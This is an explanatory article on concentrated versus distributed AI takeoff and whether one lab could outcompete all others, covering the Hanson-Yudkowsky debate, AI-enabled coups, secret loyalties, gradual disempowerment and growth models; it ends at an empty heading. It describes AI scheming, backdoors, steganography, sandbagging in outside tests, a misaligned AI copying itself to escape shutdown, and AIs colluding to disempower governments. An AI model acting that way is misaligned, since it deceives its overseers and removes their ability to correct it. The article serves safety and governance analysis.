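# Concentrated and distributed AI takeoff: concentration of power and whether one lab could outcompete all others

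## What concentrated and distributed takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far more capable than people. In a concentrated takeoff, that transition happens within one AI system, project, company or country. In a distributed takeoff, many systems, companies and countries advance together. A takeoff would be concentrated if, for example, one company automated its research while its competitors still depended on human staff, and within a year its systems could do things that nobody else's could. It would be distributed if a dozen companies in several countries kept releasing comparable systems throughout the transition.

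A takeoff can be concentrated among countries but distributed among companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set out two scenarios for 2028. In the first, democracies hold a commanding lead in AI, and in the second, China competes close to the frontier. The first would be an example of such a takeoff if several American companies shared the lead.

Much of the interest in the subject comes from fear of concentration of power, where a few people or AI systems can impose their will and nobody else can check them. Because either people or AI systems could end up with the power, writers usually separate misuse from misalignment. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) describes misuse as "humans using AIs to do bad things" and misalignment as "AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things", then proposes treating both as the work of "misaligned coalitions" of humans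 and AIs. Misuse includes a terrorist group getting a model to design a bioweapon, or a general staging an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, as when a model copies itself to an outside server to escape a shutdown its developers wanted.

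An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving AI. Yudkowsky traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. In the classic version, AI writes better AI software, which then writes even better software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps manufacture more of them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Tom Davidson's March 2025 estimate that one year would most likely contain three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten.

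A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, even if they resist together. A developer would have one if its AI could disable every other country's weapons and computers while protecting its own. Having the best product on the market falls far short of that. *Alignment is not all you need* describes the fear that whoever gets advanced AI first might gain permanent military, economic or political dominance.

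### The debate of 2008

People argued about concentrated takeoff long before they used the phrase. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

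Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The firm sells very little, uses its improvements privately to build better tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community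 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count because better software did not change the brains of Engelbart's staff, whereas an AI that improved AI research would improve the researcher. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If capability y rises at a constant rate m, then y = mt. If the rate of improvement depends on capability itself, then dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would follow exactly this curve, only that such a loop should either stall or accelerate beyond a pace people could follow, with little room in between. One commenter objected, rightly it seems, that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish fast growth from slow. The equation also has only one y, so it cannot show whether the growth takes place in one project or across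 a whole economy.

Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for that, about sharing between AIs. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another, so he expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. Hanson, in Yudkowsky's summary, instead expected a large and varied population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and grow quickly as a group. Later developments support Hanson on this point. Developers can now use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt Chinese labs' efforts to distil American models, which implies that capabilities can spread between labs.

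Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor pull further ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that keep competitors close together, such as leaks of information and reliance on one another's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added more, above all the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its next input. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be. Hanson pointed out that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

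Yudkowsky replied by describing three kinds of technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, no project dominates, even when everyone hoards discoveries. If it is somewhat steep, a project that hoards can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If it has cliffs, a single further discovery can make one project able to take over the world, even if everyone has shared all their earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky thought AI was the third kind. Hanson answered that a claim so far outside human experience needed a very good argument, and he was still asking for one when the debate wound down.

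Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. These estimates don't carry over to the present, because developers no longer write their leading systems by hand and a lab could outcompete the others without a sudden jump. The underlying question is still relevant. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky recalled it as whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources or a large part of civilisation would take part.

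### Ngo's change of terms

In the years after the debate, discussion shifted to the speed of takeoff. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected more than a dozen competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

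These usages conflict. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that Christiano's "slow" takeoff could well finish sooner than a "fast" one, because AI would start speeding up AI research earlier. A commenter added that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Hanson as expecting a gradual takeoff, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, but Barnett points out that Hanson's own model has the economy doubling within months. Hanson's objection was to the idea that one project would leave the others behind.

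Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, responded to that complaint in a 2024 comment. Ngo preferred to ask whether a takeoff would be concentrated or distributed, rather than use "fast" and "slow" or substitutes such as "sharp" and "smooth", and gave three reasons.

One is that people who care about speed often care about concentration. They may say a fast takeoff matters because it would leave only a few points of leverage, such as one company's model or computers, that let whoever controls them steer the outcome. In a fast takeoff, as the textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains, capabilities might double every month, then every week, then every day. A lead is the calendar time between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching it. A capability gap is the difference between what their best systems can do at the same moment. At that pace, a lead of a few months could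 mean a very large capability gap. Only the front-runner's systems would then matter much, which could make the takeoff easier to regulate but also easier to hijack.

Ngo also expected the new terms to provoke better debates, because they raise the concrete question of how a single lab would outcompete everyone else. Answering it requires discussing researchers, chips, spies, customers and armies, which arguments over "sharp" and "smooth" can leave out. Concentration of power is also a concern for both misuse and misalignment, so the same lab could alarm people who fear a dictator and people who fear a rogue AI.

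### Speed and concentration come apart

A fast or slow takeoff can be either concentrated or distributed, though the point about leverage suggests that a fast takeoff may also be concentrated.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, takeoff is fast and concentrated. One project's AI becomes able to improve itself and surpasses everything else in the world within weeks or months, before anyone has time to copy it.

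A takeoff can also be fast and distributed. AI systems could design chips, run the factories that make them and build more factories in many countries at once, with output doubling every few months and no firm owning more than part of the supply chain. Hanson expected growth of roughly this speed and breadth. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that an intelligence explosion that includes chip production as well as software would spread power more broadly across the industrial base and be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states heavily.

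A takeoff could be both slow and concentrated if a bloc of countries deployed AI a little earlier and more widely than others, earned more from it, spent the proceeds on more hardware, and repeated this for years until nobody could catch up. The research organisation RAND modelled this kind of competition and found several routes to such an outcome, though under other conditions the competitors converge. There is reason to doubt that a single project could do the same. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws its author's earlier argument that a project could keep its lead through a slow takeoff and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Progress speeds up during a takeoff, so a three-year lead represents more and more progress. If the leading project produces only a small fraction of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout is almost as hard as stretching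 a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

The slow and distributed case looks most like an ordinary industry. A 2026 paper from Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a possible AI market in which a boom in defence and dual-use technology helps smaller countries and developers win a larger share, and it is harder for one or two actors to dominate.

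The speed and timing of takeoff still somewhat affect concentration. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow takeoff probably brings in more actors, but argues that if it comes soon, the companies already leading are more likely to stay ahead.

### Who develops AI, who provides it and who controls it

"Concentrated" is also ambiguous. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, welcomed Ngo's change of subject and distinguished three dimensions of concentration. Development is concentrated if a few organisations make most of the leading models. Provision is concentrated if a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Concentrated development need not mean concentrated provision, since a developer can license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control concerns who decides what the systems do. It would be extremely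 concentrated if every major AI system obeyed the US president, and extremely dispersed if billions of users each set their own AI to work on their own tasks.

In 2024 Barnett saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, but found that control was still spread among a great many users. The judgement about development has held up. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, written in 2026, names just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as defining the course of AI, and says the race between them is too close to call. Whether control is also concentrated matters for misalignment, since Barnett thinks a single misaligned AI is much less likely to overpower everyone while control stays dispersed.

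A commenter objected that some of the dimensions depend on others, because whoever develops the models or owns the computers that run them can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected this to happen during a takeoff. On this view, users have control only as long as the company allows it.

Barnett replied with a comparison to Amazon, which rents out servers. Amazon could in principle take them all back, but it depends on its customers' money, so in practice the customers decide what the servers run. Contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect bank depositors, who control their accounts although the bank holds the money. The AIs might also resist a breach. Barnett conceded that outsiders could be wrong about who is in charge, and that a government able to nationalise AI may have held control all along. Users could also be mistaken if the AI has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition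 that someone deliberately puts into an AI system so that it serves a particular person or group.

The reply works well for ordinary times but is weaker for a takeoff, which is when the commenter expected the cut-off. Amazon rents out its servers because customers will pay more for them than Amazon could earn by using them itself. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion might gain far more by using its computers for its own research, so it would have less commercial reason to keep serving customers. Contracts and law would still apply, but they restrain a company only if a court or a government can enforce them in time.

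### What one lab would have to do

Ngo asks how one lab would win. To outcompete everyone else, a lab would have to meet the five conditions below, though no single author lists them in this form.

1. It leads when AI research becomes largely automated. A company that was ahead three years earlier and has since slipped gets little from having been first.

2. Feedback widens its lead. Its AI has to improve its next AI faster than its rivals' systems improve theirs, or else bring in the money for more hardware, as in RAND's model. Otherwise the lab simply stays a few months ahead.

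3. Rivals cannot catch up by diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the leader to others by publication, hiring, purchase, copying or theft. Hanson's information leaks belong here. So do distillation and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

4. The lab's capability turns into economic, cyber or military power. An AI that proves theorems beyond the reach of every other system does not thereby disarm an army.

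5. Governments and rivals fail to stop it. Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on this in 2008, when Yudkowsky said that a takeoff lasting two years would still support the argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping security for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

These conditions affect one another. Very fast feedback would leave rivals less time to copy and governments less time to act, so multiplying guessed probabilities for the five conditions as if they were independent may underestimate the chance that all five hold. The dependence can also hurt the lab's chances. If it has to sell access to its best model to pay for the next one, it gives its rivals outputs to train on.

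## Threat models: how misuse and misalignment share a concern about concentrated power

If one lab met all five conditions, its AI could overpower any government that resisted. Everyone else would then depend on whoever directed that AI. This might be the lab's chief executive, a president who had taken over the lab, or the AI itself if nobody could control it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how people could use AI to seize power. In the post announcing the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson compares this threat with AI takeover, in which AI seizes power for itself.

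| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

"Superhuman" here means better than the top human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson thinks the concrete ways of seizing power are largely "like-for-like" whether a person or a misaligned AI is seizing it. For example, a general could use such an AI to hack into the army's drones, or a misaligned AI could hack into them for its own ends.

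In either case, AI labour has to replace many human supporters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of eight would do a month's thinking in a day, although faster thinking means fewer copies on the same chips. The range is so wide that it's only a rough guide, but even a million expert workers who never leak information or resign would greatly help a conspiracy.

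### How each risk factor would help a person or an AI

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. They focus on coups led by company executives, heads of state or military officers. Some of these conditions would also help a misaligned AI, though to different degrees.

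Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A workforce of loyal AI systems would remove this obstacle. In one of the report's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. A coup leader might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

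Davidson and colleagues don't expect this kind of loyalty by default, because there will be pressure for AI systems to obey the law, especially in the armed forces. But leaders have reasons to push for loyalty even if they aren't planning a coup. The alternative, an AI that follows the law, is also hard to specify, because the specification has to cover constitutional crises, in which authorities disagree about what the law is.

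Replacing soldiers with robots would help a misaligned AI as well as a president, because fewer people would be left to disobey either one. But robots that actually obeyed the president would be an obstacle to an AI with other plans, which would have to hack or deceive them, perhaps by feeding them false reports.

Secret loyalties resemble misalignment much more closely. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would then build the same loyalty into its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running the army's equipment. Davidson and colleagues compare this to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Scheming, however, would emerge from training without anyone intending it. A scheming AI that did the research could pass on its own goals in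 the same way.

An AI with such a secret loyalty would pursue its master's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a simple backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few rare inputs. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take many skilled people. Automated research would remove the need for those people. Auditors might still find evidence of the loyalty in the training data if instilling it requires an unusual kind of training, but scheming that emerges from ordinary training would leave no such trace.

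A company can gain exclusive access to the best AI by pulling far ahead of its competitors, and a small group can gain it within a company. Employees can typically use the newest models months before the public, and with fewer restrictions. As the models become more dangerous, a company will probably let fewer employees use them, and once AI does the research, the human researchers no longer need access. A handful of executives might then be the only people who know what the best model can do. They could also have it deliberately underperform in outside tests.

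A misaligned AI doesn't need any person to have exclusive access to it, but it would benefit from being far more capable than every other AI and from having few people able to notice what it was doing. If one project is far ahead, outsiders may also lack the expertise to audit its systems. But a company that keeps its model from the public also keeps it from criminals who might remove its safeguards and set it loose, so restricting access has some benefit even for people who mainly fear misalignment.

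The risk factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal systems can build secretly loyal ones, and exclusive access to the best research AI makes the secret loyalty harder for others to detect. A secretly loyal AI can help its master fully while doing worse work for everyone else and giving them bad advice. In the report's longest scenario, the US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of all its advanced AI development, and he gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, and an AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He agrees, and the army's robots eventually surround the White House on his orders.

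The AI adviser comes up with the plan in this story. If it had been misaligned, events could have gone the same way until after the coup, when the robots might have stopped obeying Reeves. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that someone might stage a successful coup with deceptively misaligned AI, and that the AI might then take power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* explains why a coup attempt would be a good opportunity for such an AI. Most people would oppose the plot, so its leader couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI and would have to trust it. An AI that wanted power could therefore look for ambitious people and offer to help them, much as the conquistadors gained ground by allying with one local faction against another.

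### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. It made sense while AI systems were tools, but as they become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful on its own, and it will then behave much like an AI that chose to do the same thing itself.

Ngo adds that the two problems call for much the same technical work. A company can use much of the same infrastructure to monitor its AI's behavior for misalignment and its users' requests for misuse. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well until it starts to pursue a different policy, and an AI with a backdoor behaves well until it receives a hidden signal that someone trained it to react to. In either case, testers have to look for the inputs that trigger the change. Ngo also compares steganography, where AIs hide messages to one another in innocent-looking text, with jailbreaking,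 where a person words a request so that an AI ignores its safety training. In both, an input leads an AI to do something bad, and the main difference is whether an AI or a human wrote it.

These parallels are convincing for detection but less so for prevention. A developer can prevent backdoors by controlling who can change the training data, but that doesn't prevent a bad goal from emerging from data everyone has approved.

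Ngo also argues that, for governance, the more important question is who the actor is. People usually treat bioweapons as a misuse problem with terrorists as the main actors, which suggests restricting open-weight models. But states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone worried about states might want more open models, because they help defenders. Threats from misaligned AI vary as much. An AI running on a server in the Bahamas, one that a company has deployed to a million people, and one used throughout a major army all pose different threats.

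This is why Ngo prefers to speak of misaligned coalitions, whose members are trying to grab power illegitimately. Examples would include a terrorist group with a capable model and a law-breaking corporation. Outsiders often won't know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and Ngo thinks they usually don't need to. This seems right in the Reeves scenario, since an official trying to stop the coup would have to secure the robots and audit the models whether humans or AIs were behind it.

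The word "illegitimate" is the weak point, because it can exclude power gained legally. Davidson and colleagues mention a company that grows faster than the rest of the economy for so long that it owns most of the country, perhaps without breaking any law, but they set this path aside without judging how plausible it is. The company could end up with as much power as a dictator even if nobody involved counts as part of a misaligned coalition.

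### Recklessness, weak actors and strong ones

AI researcher David Krueger had already criticized a similar distinction in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger objects that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted and "misuse" suggests a villain, and expects neither. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger calls most of the danger "structural" and compares it to climate change.

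Several readers defended the old terms. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to tell newcomers that AI might kill people even if its makers didn't want it to, because newcomers tend to assume that the worry is about malicious people. But Byrnes agreed that the two categories leave something out. If two countries each order their AI to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, the AIs have done roughly what they were told, and neither country need have acted maliciously.

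Rob Bensinger considered the case of someone who tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI. He counted it as an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference if the AI doesn't carry them out. That classification works in hindsight, but Ngo's broader category is useful beforehand, when nobody, perhaps not even the would-be dictator, would know whether the case was misuse or an accident.

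Krueger's point matters for concentration because a race between labs could lead to either misalignment or a coup. A company that fears losing might skip safety tests, which makes misalignment more likely, or give its chief executive unchecked use of the best model to move faster, which makes a coup more likely.

Some AI safety researchers divide misuse into two kinds. In the first, AI enables weak actors to do enormous harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce bioweapons and failed, but a similar group with a capable model might succeed. This is a problem only where AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. In the second, people who are already powerful use AI to gain far more power over everyone else. For example, a president could use it to install a permanent regime.

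A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which helps against outsiders such as a cult. This helps much less against the company's own chief executive, who may be able to use a version without the refusals. Protecting the model from theft doesn't stop an executive or a government that has full permission to use it. Refusals may still have some value, since a plotter would need the unrestricted version and the company could make that difficult to get. But a lot of abuse of power looks like ordinary government business, so a model that refuses to plan a coup might still help an agency sort through surveillance data on dissidents.

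This division roughly matches the one between distributed and concentrated takeoff. Ngo associates small-scale actors with the risks of decentralisation and large-scale actors with the risks of centralisation, and worries that the AI safety field could split into opposing camps over which risks to fear.

### When better alignment helps the wrong person

The comparison between misuse and misalignment works less well once alignment research succeeds. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as how far an AI acts as its developer intended. Alignment reduces the risk that an AI pursues goals nobody wanted. It also reduces misuse by customers, since an aligned chatbot is more likely to refuse to help a user build a bioweapon. But if the principal, meaning whoever the AI is aligned with, wants to misuse it, better alignment increases the risk. Guest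 et al. call this the bad principal problem.

Their example is an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming some and giving reasons. The problem was that the model was very well aligned with its user. OpenAI never meant to release this version, but it shows what a fully obedient model might do for a bad principal.

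Progress on alignment could make AI takeover less likely and a coup more likely. As Davidson and colleagues note, people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, because they couldn't rely on it. An AI that is loyal, or that successfully pretends to be, removes this deterrent.

How serious the conflict is depends on what developers align AI to. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* wanted models to have some idea of what a good purpose is, so that they would resist an engineer who tried to make himself "god-emperor". An AI like that would be much less useful to a bad principal. Another commenter feared that if the AI's values turned out to be terrible, nobody could correct it, because it was built to resist correction. That commenter preferred AI that people can adjust, despite the danger of a coup. Both concerns seem justified. An AI that refuses to help with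 coups is harder for its owners to misuse, but the more it relies on its own judgement about when to refuse, the more important it is that its judgement is good.

### Whether dispersed control protects against misalignment

A distributed takeoff would make a coup harder, because rivals with similar AI could resist. Whether it would also protect against misaligned AI is more disputed.

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Barnett describes a common fear that all the world's powerful AIs could in effect merge into one agent with one goal, which might then find it worthwhile to overthrow humanity. He thinks this would require a single will to direct all of them, which is much less likely if control stays dispersed and users fine-tune their AIs (give them extra training) for different purposes.

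In *Could a company overpower nations?*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a situation in which this protection might fail. Cotra expects that every army will eventually depend on AI to defend it against the other side's AI. Developers will probably train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks the training could easily give the systems reasons to undermine human control. The AIs running the American and Chinese armies might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the two systems had different goals.

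Barnett's argument covers AIs that go wrong separately, because one user chose a bad goal or one round of fine-tuning failed, while Cotra's covers AIs that go wrong together because they were trained the same way. Dispersing control among users does little about a fault that was already in the model when they received it. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that someone could design a secret loyalty to survive later fine-tuning, so that a whole workforce of seemingly different systems would inherit it from one compromised model. With only a few leading developers, billions of users may be relying on a handful of original models.

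In Cotra's scenario, two AIs with different goals would have trouble trusting each other, since each might gain by betraying the other or by exposing the plot to its own government in return for more freedom. Cotra says only that they "may" cooperate. Cooperation would depend on whether they could communicate unnoticed and make promises that the other believed, which researchers can partly test in experiments. For now, it seems reasonable to think that dispersed control offers some protection against misalignment, but much less than one would expect from the number of users.

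Cotra considers a single leader dangerous even if misalignment is not a problem. If one company's AI became vastly better than all others, people might have to rely entirely on that AI to protect them from the same AI. The company could sell its AI to the army and the police while keeping the systems loyal to itself, or keep the best version private and use it to develop weapons. Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but notes that a closer race leaves each of them less slack for work on alignment and control. People who mainly fear a dictator could therefore welcome close competition that alarms people who mainly fear rogue AI.

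### Whether human or AI takeover would be worse

If a measure lowers one risk and raises the other, it matters how bad each outcome would be. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough Forethought research note, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, because AIs and people get their values differently. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and life often still rewards this. Developers work hard to reward AI for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can watch its behaviour far more closely than a society can watch its members.

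But the humans or AIs that seize power wouldn't be typical. Davidson accepts that this changes the comparison, because we know much less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moral scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs, and that only those who score below −2 seize power. About 2% of humans score that low, and they average about −2.4. About 16% of AIs do, and they average about −3.6, so the AIs that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AIs have better values on average.

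Davidson gives two reasons to discount this. Whether an AI seizes power probably depends more on whether it respects rules and accepts correction than on how good its goals are, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence of bad goals. And the people who seize power may be unusually bad, since they are more likely to be ruthless and self-obsessed. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which AI is less likely to be. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who took AI advice could avoid them too.

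*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges that today's polite chatbots may be a poor guide to future AI, which may get most of its training from automated tasks that reward getting things done. Drives that come from such training could lead AI to fill the future with things that people would find worthless. The more developers rely on rewarding results, the weaker the case that human takeover might be worse. One commenter thought Davidson's argument would be right only if alignment turns out to be easy.

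Another commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that had taken over would have unpredictable goals, many of which could lead to extinction. A second replied that past conquerors were sometimes nice to people because they needed them, but that a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AIs would have no such reason. The answer was that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want them to cower, and that a terrible regime can still end as long as humans survive. This last point seems the strongest reason to consider AI takeover worse, though it is somewhat weaker if AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely.

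A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that if human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover would destroy all of it, anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover above 10% should prefer a human takeover that rules it out. The expected loss from AI takeover would then be greater than the tenth lost to human takeover.

Another commenter objected that a coup leader has to rely on the AI to seize power, so a misaligned AI could easily keep it. If the AI hands power to the leader instead, alignment was probably going well, and AI would probably not have taken over even without the coup. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, not futures in which AI did. A third commenter doubted that a successful coup would be such strong evidence of alignment, since misaligned AI might leave a human leader in place for as long as the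 leader was useful in international politics. It is hard to say whether that would count as human or AI takeover, and Ngo suggested dropping the distinction in cases like this.

### The dangers of a distributed takeoff

Having several AI developers instead of a single winner would create more chances for something to go wrong. If ten projects each independently had a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This equals the risk of catastrophe only if one such AI could cause a catastrophe whatever the other nine could do. If the other nine could contain it, more projects might make the world safer, so the risk depends on whether AI favours attack or defence.

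The same applies to people. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* objects to the proposal to give most people powerful, obedient AI because some of them would be vicious enough to use it for mass destruction. Nobody could prepare for every new kind of attack, so preventing them all would seem to require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power the proposal was meant to avoid. This argument is strongest for AI that can invent new weapons. It hardly applies to AI that mainly helps people write software or run a business, which society could distribute widely without watching everyone.

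*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a dilemma between control and distribution, in which measures against one bad scenario can make another more likely. For instance, letting only the government and a few trusted companies use the best models will make it harder for terrorists to get help with a bioweapon, but also for citizens to resist a government that abuses those models.

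In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without any abrupt takeover. This danger is a detailed example of structural risk, and it requires neither a terrorist nor a rogue AI.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Suppose that AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs. Companies and governments would each have reason to replace people, since a company that keeps its human staff would lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind a rival state. As people earn less from work, they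 have less to spend and less leverage from striking, and the state collects more of its taxes from AI companies than from workers. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' work, and they usually have poor political records. Elections might continue, but governments would have few other reasons to pay attention to voters.

David Duvenaud, another of the authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that humanity might lose its position much as the English aristocracy and monarchy did. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening, yet mostly took no part in the huge new source of wealth. English kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

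The comparison can also support a more hopeful view. Industrialisation made most people outside the aristocracy better off, and aristocrats could lose influence without becoming poor. If AI makes the world far richer, people might hold a shrinking share of power and still live better than before by trading with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. But aristocrats kept their property because courts and parliaments, still run by people with similar interests, continued to protect it. Humans would need AI-run institutions to keep respecting their property after those institutions stopped depending on human labour, which is much less certain.

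Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coups report, thinks power could also become extremely concentrated in this way. Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to operate at human speed, and might not work in a world with AI workforces. A leader with a vast and very fast workforce might bypass them. For example, a court that takes two years to rule on an executive's powers offers little protection if AI can reorganise the whole government in a month.

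Gradual disempowerment need not concentrate power in a few hands, however. Power might stay spread among thousands of competing companies and AI systems, none able to impose its will on the rest. Preventing any one lab from winning would not prevent this kind of disempowerment.

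## Growth models: how a lead of months can become a large gap in capability

Suppose two labs improve their AI at the same pace and one is three months ahead. If AI lets the leader work twice as fast throughout those three months, it makes six months of progress at the old pace, and if it works ten times as fast, it makes thirty. The rival may speed up just as much when it reaches the same point, so the lead can stay at three months while the capability gap becomes ten times as large.

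Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, so that the same result needs half the computing power. Three months of progress at that rate makes software about 1.4 times as efficient, six months twice as efficient, and thirty months 32 times as efficient. If both labs had the same chips, a leader with thirty months' more progress could run 32 AI workers for every one that its rival could run.

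With such a gap, seizing the leading lab may be enough for a president to steer the takeoff, whereas seizing one of several nearly equal labs would leave the others with systems about as good. Cotra notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects AI that improves AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for the same reason.

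*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The arithmetic above doesn't show that the advantage would be durable. If both labs end up working at ten times the old speed, the leader stays thirty months of progress ahead. Whether the gap then widens or closes depends on whether progress keeps accelerating.

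### A model of two labs

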